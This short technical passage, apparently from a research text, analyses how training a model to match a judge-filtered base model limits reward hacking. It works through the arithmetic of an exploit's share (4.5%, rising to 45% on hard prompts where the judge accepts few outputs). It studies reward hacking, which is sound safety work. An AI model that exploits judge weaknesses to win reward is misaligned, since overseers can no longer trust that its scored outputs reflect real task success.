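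Matching the filtered model also limits reward hacking, even if the judge stays the same. An exploit's share of the filtered model's outputs is the rate at which the base model writes it, times the rate at which the judge accepts it, divided by the judge's overall acceptance rate. Suppose the base model writes an exploit 1% of the time, the judge accepts it 90% of the time, and the judge accepts 20% of all outputs. The exploit then makes up 4.5% of the filtered model's outputs, whereas ordinary reward training could raise its share to nearly 100%. The protection is much weaker on hard prompts, where the judge accepts fewer outputs. If it accepts only 2%, the same exploit makes up 45% of the filtered model's outputs.
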